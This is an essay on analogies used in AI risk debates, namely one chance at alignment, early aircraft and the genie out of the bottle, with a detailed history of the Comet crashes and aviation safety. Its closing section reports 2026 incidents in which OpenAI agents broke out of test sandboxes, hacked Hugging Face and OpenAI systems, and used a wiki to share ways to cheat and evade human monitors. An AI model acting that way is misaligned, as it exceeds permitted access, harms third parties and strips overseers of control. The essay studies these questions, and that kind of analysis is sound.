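# Analogies for AI risk and their limits: one chance, early aircraft and the genie out of the bottle

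## The three comparisons and what each is meant to prove

Arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rely heavily on comparisons, and three of them recur. The first likens creating a very capable AI to a task that allows only one attempt, because a serious failure would leave no chance to try again. The second likens AI to early aircraft, which killed many of the people who flew them and became safe as engineers learned from the crashes. The third likens releasing an AI system to letting a genie out of its bottle, because the release can't be undone. If the aircraft comparison holds, developers should build systems, watch what breaks and fix it, but if either of the others holds, much of the safety work has to be done before a system is built or released.

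Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Nobody has built one. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that last condition, because a system that behaves well while observed may behave differently when it is not.

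Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a country or the whole world. Its gravest form is existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined this as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. His list of possible causes includes a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

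### The arguments in outline

The one-chance argument goes like this:

1. Engineers usually make a technology safe through a learning loop: something fails, people survive the failure, notice it, explain it, correct it and carry the lesson into the next design.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, or take control for good, if it tried.
3. Nobody could recover from that failure, so nobody could use what it taught.
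4. Tests on weaker systems may not show how a system will behave once it is strong enough to succeed.
5. Therefore alignment has to work the first time it really matters, and developers cannot rely on trial and error to get there.

The argument depends on premise 4 more than its place in the list suggests. The premise concerns transfer, the degree to which lessons from weaker or safely tested systems hold for stronger or fully deployed ones. If transfer is good, developers could learn from a thousand trials before the attempt that counts, and "one chance" would be like a final exam after years of practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has made the most detailed case for the argument, expects transfer to fail at that attempt.

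The argument from early aircraft:

1. Early aircraft were dangerous, and nobody had a complete theory of how to make them safe.
2. They became safe because people tested them, studied the crashes and repaired the faults.
3. AI systems are also machines that people can test, study and repair.
4. Therefore AI will become safe by the same route, and nobody needs to solve the whole problem in advance.

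People who argue this way expect AI to cause accidents, but they think the accidents will be small enough to learn from. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, makes the argument using turbojets. Its supporters can add that nobody in 1903 could have designed a safe airliner just by thinking hard about it.

The genie argument:

1. Some releases are irreversible: after them no one can restore the earlier state, whatever anyone learns later.
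2. A developer who publishes a model with open weights lets anyone download, run and modify its parameters (the numbers that make it work), and cannot recall the copies.
3. People may discover what a model can do, or what others can do with it, only after its release.
4. Therefore the developer has to judge the danger beforehand, and should hold back when the doubt is serious.

The genie here is the one that escapes, rather than the one that grants a wish too literally.

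The one-chance argument and the aircraft argument directly conflict. Proponents of both agree that learning from failures works wherever it is possible, but they disagree about whether it is possible with superintelligence. The genie argument addresses a separate question, whether a model can be recalled after its release. A model that can't be recalled can still do little harm, and a system could seize power without anyone having released it.

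Bostrom classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), which helps to distinguish the three comparisons. An air crash is terminal for the passengers but endurable for everyone else, which is why people in aviation could learn from it. The one-chance argument concerns a loss that is terminal for everyone. An irreversible release could well be endurable, because Bostrom counts a disaster as endurable if people find ways to cope with it, even if they cannot undo it.

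### Where they come from

The idea behind the one-chance argument is older than today's AI systems. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom observed that people learned how to handle danger from repeated disasters, such as car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes, Chernobyl and two world wars. Terrible as these were, humanity survived and could adjust. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He wanted people to use foresight instead of reacting, and to be willing to pay for prevention before anyone had seen the disaster. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

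Bostrom's remark is true almost by definition, since nobody can learn from a loss that is terminal for everyone. But the definition cannot establish that AI poses a risk of this kind, and critics dispute that it does. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) denies both that humans are powerful enough to build something that could annihilate humanity and that they are too weak to recover from their own design errors. Anyone who accepts this view will reject premises 2 and 3 of the one-chance argument and doesn't need to dispute its logic.

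Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, brought the idea to a wider public in an NHPR article, *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017). He was optimistic, provided that wisdom kept ahead of the technology's growing power, but in a line quoted by MIT News he said this "requires ditching our outdated strategy of learning from mistakes." In talks he has illustrated the old strategy with fire, which came long before the fire extinguisher, and the car, which came before the seat belt and the airbag. He thinks it is a poor strategy for nuclear weapons and for AI that matches humans at every task. His model is NASA's preparation for Apollo 11, which involved working through everything that could go wrong on a flight where no one could come to help. The example doesn't fit his argument perfectly, because Apollo 11 followed a series of earlier flights and a 1967 ground fire that killed three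 astronauts and led to a redesign of the capsule.

The genie comparison is an everyday English idiom with no single author, and people use it for any technology they expect to spread. Bostrom makes a similar point in another passage of his paper. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected, and the work quickly appeared in the open scientific literature. Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain the results of open biotechnology research, however grave the danger.

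### How an argument by analogy works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds in two cases, whether or not the things in them resemble each other. So the aviation comparison can hold even though AI doesn't physically resemble an aircraft.

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets out the form of an argument from analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The argument compares a source case, which people understand, with a target case, which they want to understand. The two are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further property, so the target plausibly has that property or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found a general rule that separates good analogical inferences from bad ones. Counting similarities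 is not enough, because many of them are irrelevant to the conclusion.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for an argument by analogy. First, the source and target cases should share observable features. Second, those features should be causally connected, in the source, to the property that the argument carries over. Third, nothing essential to the source should be known to be missing from the target. The analogy between heat and a fluid failed the third condition when physicists found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha thinks the first condition is too narrow, because mathematicians reason by analogy without observing anything, and the second too strict. He keeps the core of the second and third by requiring a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the carried-over property, and no critical difference in the target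 that would break that connection.

Galileo's inference that the Moon has mountains passes the test. Through his telescope in 1610, he saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, beyond the edge of the advancing sunlight. On Earth, mountain tops catch the rising sun before the valleys below because they are higher, and light and shadow work the same way on the Moon. The Earth is the source, the Moon is the target, and the property carried over is having mountains. The Moon has no forests or seas, but this difference doesn't matter because neither would produce the points of light.

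Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun and get their light from it, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid listed more likenesses than Galileo did, but his argument is much weaker because hardly any of them explain why the Earth has life. John Stuart Mill thought people knew too little about the planets for the argument to count, while Susan Stebbing found it not implausible because Reid claimed so little. Bartha therefore distinguishes between two things an analogy may try to show: that an idea deserves serious consideration, or that it has a particular degree of probability. People often quarrel about AI because one side makes the first, more modest claim and the other takes it for the second.

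Applied to the three comparisons, the test asks for something different in each case.

| Comparison | Source case | What produced the result there | What must hold for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance | An attempt beyond rescue, such as a crewed Moon flight | Nobody could reach the craft to put a fatal fault right | A misaligned system could win outright, and earlier tests do not settle how it will behave |
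| Early aircraft | Aviation since the first powered flights | Each crash left people able to study it, and the lesson fitted the next design | Failures stay survivable and explicable, and their lessons transfer |
| Genie | Something that spreads once released, such as published research on a virus | Copies lie beyond anyone's reach | Copies of a model outlast any recall, and people can do serious harm with them |

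An analogy is normally a first step, and an experiment then tests it. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, guessed that pointed metal would attract both, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails as morphine did, and guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it relieved pain. With superintelligence, the decisive experiment is the event that people want to avoid. Both sides have to rely on partial tests of weaker systems, so the argument again depends on whether the results transfer to superintelligence.

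### Whether to argue about AI this way at all

Some writers would rather drop the comparisons. Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that most analogies for AI risk give the audience a vivid and specific picture of how future systems will behave, without a credible model to support it. His examples include a superior alien species, nuclear war and an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out. His best point is about how the analogies are selected. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had passed on a comparison with raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming and may still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why the comparison used a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised creature could turn on its keeper, but it gives no reason to think that AI probably will.

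Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea or convey a picture. He also accepts using past cases as a reference class, the set of cases from which someone estimates how likely an outcome is, provided they look for all the relevant cases and not only those that suit their view. Otherwise he wants arguments about the AI systems themselves. Readers replied that these systems do not exist yet, and that Barnett's own expectation, of AI entering society gradually under growing oversight, was also a picture. Their reply is fair, but it does not explain how to choose between the chimpanzee analogy and the retriever analogy.

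Other critics share his unease. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) discusses the "stochastic parrot", a name for language models that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. The metaphor is literally true of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the statistics of its text, but the finished model can do things that this objective doesn't describe. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a forum post, uses cigarettes to show the basic form of such arguments: AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good; governments regulate cigarettes; so they should regulate AI. The argument works only if AI and cigarettes are alike in the relevant ways, which has to be shown separately.

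Matthijs Maas took a milder view in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI. He collected 55 analogies for AI, including brains, aliens and electricity, and doubted that anyone could do without analogies. He wanted people to notice the assumptions that a comparison brings with it. In one experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health remedies, though most of them still preferred law and order.

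One of his cases is directly relevant to the genie. People who see AI as an open science favour publishing new findings whatever the risk, and people who compare it to computer security expect disclosure to help the defenders. Maas warns that this expectation may not hold for AI, because the weaknesses an AI system exploits in a society may be far harder to patch than a software flaw. In Bartha's terms, that is a critical difference. Neither the genie nor the aircraft is among his 55 comparisons, perhaps because he mostly gathered ones about what AI is and does, while these two are about what people can still do after something has gone wrong.

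James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* makes the fullest case for such analogies. Miller reasons that people can easily dismiss warnings about superintelligence as fearmongering because it has never existed. So he pairs each of thirteen ways it could go wrong with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm. In one case, Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force, through timing, terror and alliances with its discontented subjects. In another, cancer cells redirect the body's blood supply and evade its immune system without anything resembling ambition.

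Cases like these show that a small but more capable party can overpower a much larger one, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens. To do that, Miller would also have to count the expeditions that starved, lost or went home. The conquests he cites also had several causes. Pizarro took the Inca Empire during a civil war, and Miller himself notes that disease had already weakened the population. Anyone who applies the result to AI therefore has to say how much of it came from superior planning and what would replace the other causes. Someone who dismisses the record of aviation because nothing like superintelligence has ever existed cannot consistently use Cortés's conquest as evidence.

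## How aviation learned from its crashes

People began learning from aircraft crashes before anyone had flown a powered machine. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had made many successful glides when he lost control of his glider in 1896, fell and broke his neck. News of his death prompted Wilbur and Orville Wright to take up the problem of flight, and they approached it in a way meant to keep them from dying as he had.

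### The Wright brothers

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, explains in The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* that the Wright brothers saw control as the hard problem. A pilot who could steer could glide down and land if the engine failed, but a powerful engine was no help to a pilot who couldn't steer. So the brothers worked on gliders for years before they fitted a motor. Wilbur wrote that "carelessness and overconfidence are usually more dangerous than deliberately accepted risks." They sometimes flew the glider as a kite from the ground, so that a crash might break the glider but wouldn't hurt the pilot. When they did go up in it, they stayed low, over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk.

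The Wright brothers found that the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. They learned to steer by twisting the wings, designed a tail for stability and worked out how to avoid a tail spin before they added a motor. Samuel Langley, who had started earlier and had more money, worked on power first and hoped that the pilot could steer once the machine was in the air. On his last attempt, the machine crashed into the Potomac River.

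Flying remained dangerous despite the Wright brothers' caution. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration for the US Army. He was badly hurt, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died.

Crawford concludes that the Wrights had to learn by trial and error because no theory was good enough to guide them and they could not have solved the control problem without building and testing a plane. A reader replied that this is technically true but misleading. Testing a plane that nobody could control was deadly, the reader argued, so the brothers had to get most of their knowledge from kites, birds, the wind tunnel and separate tests of parts. In the reader's view, they succeeded without a reliable theory or much trial and error on the plane itself.

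The reply is right about where most of the knowledge came from, but it makes the work sound safer than it was, since Lilienthal had died flying a glider. Both readings also assume that the low-stakes trials were informative. Air flows over a small wing in a tunnel much as it flows over a large one in the sky, and a glider on a rope responds to its controls much as it does with a man aboard. The Wrights could therefore make most of their mistakes where they would do little harm. Crawford does not claim that anyone can copy this pattern directly in another field, and he gives AI as an example of such a field.

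### The Comet

Half a century later, the makers of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, also tested their aircraft extensively before it carried passengers, but one of the tests misled them. The Comet entered service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold air at about 8¼ pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. Engineers call this working pressure P. Each flight raised the cabin pressure to P and lowered it again, and many such cycles can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load it would easily bear once.

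Engineers knew of fatigue, but they expected it in wings rather than cabins. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to show no permanent damage at 1⅓ times its working pressure. De Havilland tested its cabin to twice the working pressure. Both the company and the board that certified British aircraft believed that a cabin that passed this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. When opinion began to shift, de Havilland took a cabin section it had already tested and, in 1953, put it through about 16,000 more pressure cycles. The section cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles in all. The company wanted a life of about 10,000 flights, so this looked like an ample margin.

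In the first of the three fatal break-ups, a Comet came apart in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian court blamed the storm, and the official finding has never changed. On 10 January 1954 another Comet, G-ALYP, broke up in good weather near Elba, killing all 35 aboard. The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), which ran the Comets, withdrew them the next day. A committee of engineers listed every cause it could think of, considered fire the most likely, and had the aircraft modified against each suspected fault. Nobody strengthened the cabin against fatigue, because the 18,000 cycles seemed to have ruled it out.

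The safety board that advised the minister admitted that no one had found the cause, but it recommended returning the Comet to service because "everything humanly possible" had been done. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples, killing the 21 people aboard.

After Naples the government withdrew the Comet's certificate and gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. The engineers there noticed that both aircraft had failed near the top of the climb, and that the January modifications had ruled out many other causes. They built a water tank around the fuselage of G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They pumped water into the cabin to raise the pressure and let it out again, while jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. If they had used air, a bursting cabin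 would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Because water hardly compresses, the cabin only split, so the engineers could see where the crack began and repair the cabin for another test.

G-ALYU split at the corner of an escape-hatch window after 1,830 cycles in the tank.

| Fuselage | Pressure cycles at failure | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | about 18,000 | Window corner, in the laboratory |
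| G-ALYU | 3,060 (1,230 in service and 1,830 in the tank) | Escape-hatch window, in the tank |
| G-ALYP | 1,290 | Aerial window in the cabin roof, near Elba |
| G-ALYY | 900 | Unknown, near Naples |

The inquiry heard that structures built to the same drawings can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more when the stress is high, so ordinary variation could explain why a weak cabin failed at 900 cycles and a stronger one at 3,060. The 18,000 cycles were much harder to explain by chance.

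The main explanation is that de Havilland had accidentally strengthened its test section. Stress gathers at the corner of an opening, and at 2P the metal there stretched permanently. As Kobayashi and Terada's *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* explains, the surrounding metal sprang back when the pressure fell, leaving the stretched patch in compression. Each later cycle had to overcome that compression before it could pull the metal apart, so cracks took far longer to start. No Comet that carried passengers had been through a 2P test, so none had this protection. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, puts the life of the production aircraft at only around 1,000 flights.

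The test section was also only part of a cabin, and the stiff bulkhead that closed it off near the critical windows changed the stress around them. Designers had estimated the stress near the corners at 28,000 pounds per square inch, averaged over two or three inches of skin. Cracks begin where stress peaks, and Farnborough's gauges, placed as close to the edge as possible, indicated a peak of about 43,000, roughly two-thirds of the metal's breaking strength. The court warned against comparing this peak directly with the designers' average.

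The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet, but investigators needed the wreck to find out whether it had destroyed the one that crashed near Elba. The navy searched the seabed with television cameras, which no one had used for this before, and raised parts making up about 70 per cent of the aircraft's empty weight. Engineers threw wooden models from a balloon to see how the pieces would scatter, then used the results and the layout of the wreckage to work out where to look for the missing skin. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of an aerial window. Paint and scratches on the wing showed that the cabin had burst while the wing was still whole. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* corrects popular accounts, which usually blame the square passenger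 windows.

Even then one expert, Walter Tye, the certifying board's chief technical officer, accepted that the cabin had burst but doubted that two aircraft would both have failed so early from fatigue. But he could not name another cause, and he agreed that fatigue would be the most probable one if every other cause were ruled out. The court adopted his reasoning and reached a firmer conclusion than he did. It blamed nobody, finding that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice.

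In February 1955 the minister told the British Parliament that he accepted all the court's recommendations (Hansard, 1955). From July 1956 British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. Manufacturers now build one airframe to test static loads and another to test fatigue. They also moved towards fail-safe design, in which other parts carry the load if one cracks. Later they moved towards damage tolerance, which requires a cracked aircraft to stay safe until the next inspection can find the crack.

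De Havilland published what it had learned from the Comet crashes and discussed it with other manufacturers, including rivals. The industry learned from the Comet, but De Havilland itself did not gain much from the lessons. Its redesigned Comet 4 began flying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, and the Boeing 707 followed the same month and took most of the market.

### How the lessons became routine

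Britain held its first public inquiry into a civil air accident long before the Comet inquiry, after an airliner leaving Croydon crashed on Christmas Eve 1924 and killed all eight people aboard. Croydon Airport expanded as a result. Most countries have since set up permanent investigators. Under international rules, their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Courts deal with liability separately, which helps investigators because a pilot or mechanic who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to say nothing.

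Investigators also pass lessons between countries. The Australian Department of Civil Aviation's *Aviation Safety Digest* (1956) had a section on overseas accidents, including those of an airliner that came down in the Shannon River in Ireland and another that ran out of fuel near Pittsburgh.

The Comets carried no flight recorder. The last radio message from G-ALYP was routine and broke off mid-sentence. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had taken part in discussions of the Comet crashes, proposed in 1954 that aircraft carry a device to record voices in the cockpit, and he later built one that also stored instrument readings. Regulators eventually required recorders on airliners. A recorder can spare investigators months of reconstruction, and it is especially useful when confusion in the cockpit caused the crash, because there may be no broken part to find.

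People can learn much the same from a near miss as from a crash, provided that whoever made the mistake is willing to describe it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia because its crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made a similar mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA and NASA opened a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report mistakes. NASA runs it, removes names from the reports and passes on warnings about the hazards. The FAA generally does not penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

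Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show the regulator that the design meets the rules for certification. Many of those rules exist because of earlier accidents. In the Comet's day, the British standard required the probability of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". Under modern guidance on aircraft systems, each kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

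The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a new design might fail catastrophically in a hundred different ways. To keep the total rate from rising, each kind of failure could occur only a hundredth as often, or once per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to an aircraft's overall crash rate.

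Nobody can check such a target by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The result depends heavily on the systems being independent, and on every other assumption in the analysis. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognise and counter a faulty automatic nose-down command within seconds. Crews on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, could not, and 346 people died. As with the Comet, the type was in passenger service when the second crash happened.

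### The record in numbers

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT published the standard long-run figures in August 2024. They measure deaths per passenger boarding, including deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, because a passenger might want to know the chance of dying on a flight. The middle column below gives their worldwide figures as reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*, and the last column converts them to deaths per 100 million boardings.

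| Period | One death per | Deaths per 100 million boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 286 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 133 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 77 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 37 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 13 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 7 |

The risk has halved about every ten years, and flying in the latest period was about 39 times safer than in the first. The pace has not slowed, which surprised even Barnett. In MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, he suggests that the gains came from technology (such as collision-warning systems), training and the work of regulators and investigators, but the paper measured the trend without testing explanations for it. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from studying crashes and how much from better engines or better weather forecasts.

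The gain is also uneven. The risk in 2018–2022 was about one death per 80 million boardings in the two groups of countries with the best records, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times as high as in the top group. Barnett points out that those countries might in principle catch up faster by applying what others have learned. Investigators publish their findings to everyone, so the gap suggests that publishing lessons has little effect where countries lack the money, inspectors and training to act on them.

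Figures for a single year are less informative because so few crashes now make up the total. The crash of a China Eastern flight in 2022 accounted for 123 of the 153 passenger deaths in the two safer groups over five years. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 72 deaths on board worldwide in 2023 and 244 in 2024. In June 2025 an Air India crash at Ahmedabad killed 260 people, some of them on the ground.

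Many people died as aviation built this record. The breakup of three Comets killed 99 people, and airline accidents since then have killed tens of thousands. Most of the dead were passengers who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and people who flew later benefited most.

### Five conditions

The history suggests five conditions that had to hold for crashes to make flying safer.

1. **The people who had to learn survived the failure.** Everyone aboard the Elba Comet died, but its designers, the airline and the engineers at Farnborough did not, and they still had other Comets to test. Lilienthal could learn nothing from his last glide, though the Wrights could.

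2. **Somebody noticed it.** An airliner that falls out of the sky is hard to overlook. Other harms are easier to miss. Early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with bare hands, unaware of any danger, and many later had to have their hands amputated. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate separately that infections caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 Covid-19 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. Most of those people had probably never boarded the flight in question, and no wreck marked the place.

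3. **Investigators could explain it.** They needed evidence that outlasted the accident. The Naples wreck lay about 3,300 feet down, and the court could say only that its cause was possibly the same as at Elba. Engineers who lose a space probe often have less to go on than that. A wrong explanation can also be worse than none, as the modifications of early 1954 gave people the confidence to fly again.

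4. **People corrected the fault before it had repeated many times.** BOAC had a small fleet and could ground it in a day. The cabins also wore out at different rates, so the failures came one by one, with months between the first two over the Mediterranean and time to suspend flights after each. Had every Comet in a fleet of hundreds burst in the same week, the explanation would have come too late for all of them.

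5. **Later failures resembled the earlier ones.** Metal at the corner of an opening gathers stress in a Boeing as it does in a Comet, and it does not behave differently because someone is testing it. Even so, the resemblance was only partial. In 1988, more than thirty years after the Comet inquiry, an 18-foot length of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Fatigue was again to blame, this time along with failed bonding in the skin, and inspectors had missed both.

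## Whether AI developers can learn from failure as aircraft makers did

Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe much as jets did. In June 2023, about two weeks after AI researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then because nobody had built a turbojet, but engineers eventually made turbojets "incredibly reliable and safe," as TechSpot quoted him. According to Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, he thought people feared AI because they couldn't imagine how anyone could make it safe.

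LeCun made the other comparison in *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from the same year. He said Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a slightly flawed superintelligence to take over the world as soon as someone turns it on. LeCun compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people aboard and hope it didn't explode, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to do. He argued that airliners became safe through decades of careful refinement, and he expects the same of AI, which he would design with built-in objectives that it could not violate. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind aviation's safety record had killed thousands of passengers.

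The 1960 comparison is weaker than it looks, because jet makers did test their aircraft. De Havilland tested the Comet heavily, and three Comets still broke up with passengers aboard. Yudkowsky likewise worries that AI developers could run tests and still get the wrong answer.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs, but his position hasn't softened. On 1 October 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, Forlini (2026) reported his reaction in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear, and that present systems aren't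 clever enough to control humanity.

One part of his position is hard to reconcile with the rest. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) covered a talk in Paris at which he called large language models, the basis of today's chatbots, a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence. He is working on a different design that would learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, today's models are harmless in the long run, but developers can also learn less from their failures about machines that could reach human-like intelligence. This differs from aviation, where the lessons of the Comet carried over to the Boeing 707 because both were pressurised metal tubes.

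### Technologies that did not become safe

LeCun's 1930 comparison shows that being unable to describe a solution today doesn't prove that none exists. But in 1930 the British airship R101 crashed in France, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard. Nobody that year could have explained how to make giant passenger airships safe either, and nobody ever found a solution good enough to keep them in service.

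In a public debate in 2023, LeCun listed inventions that people had wrongly feared, including writing, the printing press and trains. Critics call this survivorship bias. Such lists include only technologies that turned out well, and leave out airships, leaded petrol and various pesticides. Anyone who estimates AI's prospects from the list has already assumed that AI belongs with the successes. No list could include a technology that had killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write it.

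The objection defeats the claim that new technologies generally become safe. It is much weaker against LeCun's argument from aviation if he rests that argument on the learning loop. He then needs to show only that what made aviation succeed is also available for AI, not that most technologies have succeeded. LeCun could even cite the airship as support. Britain gave up on airships after R101 crashed, and he told the BBC that if people realise AI isn't safe, they simply won't build it. That reply works only if people find out in time and are willing to stop.

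### Learning by releasing

AI companies also try to learn from failure, through what is known as iterative deployment. They release successive systems in steps so that problems appear, and get corrected, while they are small. OpenAI explained in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that it would learn from less powerful versions to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. So OpenAI accepts that a single attempt would be dangerous and tries to replace it with many smaller ones. The company sees how people use and abuse each release, and adjusts the next one.

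A company can only use this method to learn about systems it has released. Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened earlier, during training or internal testing, and the worst involved a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. These failures resemble test-flight accidents that damaged other people's property. Developers therefore also have to learn from failures inside the laboratory, where fewer people are watching.

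### Surviving the failures

No AI failure so far has come close to removing the people who would have to learn from it. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. Both companies investigated and published their findings.

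OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control. One of the outside investigators suggested in Planned Obsolescence that this warning might be the last. That is a personal judgement, and if progress is gradual, as LeCun expects, there would be many more warnings. A record of survivable failures cannot settle the matter, just as Otto Lilienthal's many successful glides did not rule out the crash that killed him. The record would look the same in both cases until the first critical try, when an AI system could disempower humanity if it tried.

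### Noticing them

OpenAI had several chances to notice the trouble before it reached Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with restricted connections. The timeline below draws on OpenAI's August technical report.

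| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared internal service, and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw examples of both in late May |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | An alert led staff to the test, but those on call advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found a serious break-in, closed the routes they knew of and restarted the tests |
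| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back online | Nobody at OpenAI connected the signs |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Turned to OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July began the investigation, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |

Eight days passed between the first intrusion at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that even after the alert, OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were the attackers until it contacted Hugging Face to have some stolen login details cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

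OpenAI had the evidence, but the people who saw it in May did not make its meaning clear to the people who ran the response in July. In 1974, a warning from United similarly failed to reach TWA, and aviation responded with NASA's confidential reporting system. AI has no comparable system, and its developers mostly decide for themselves what to report.

Outside researchers found another case. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months, sharing ways to cheat and to avoid human monitors. The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and said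 nothing publicly.

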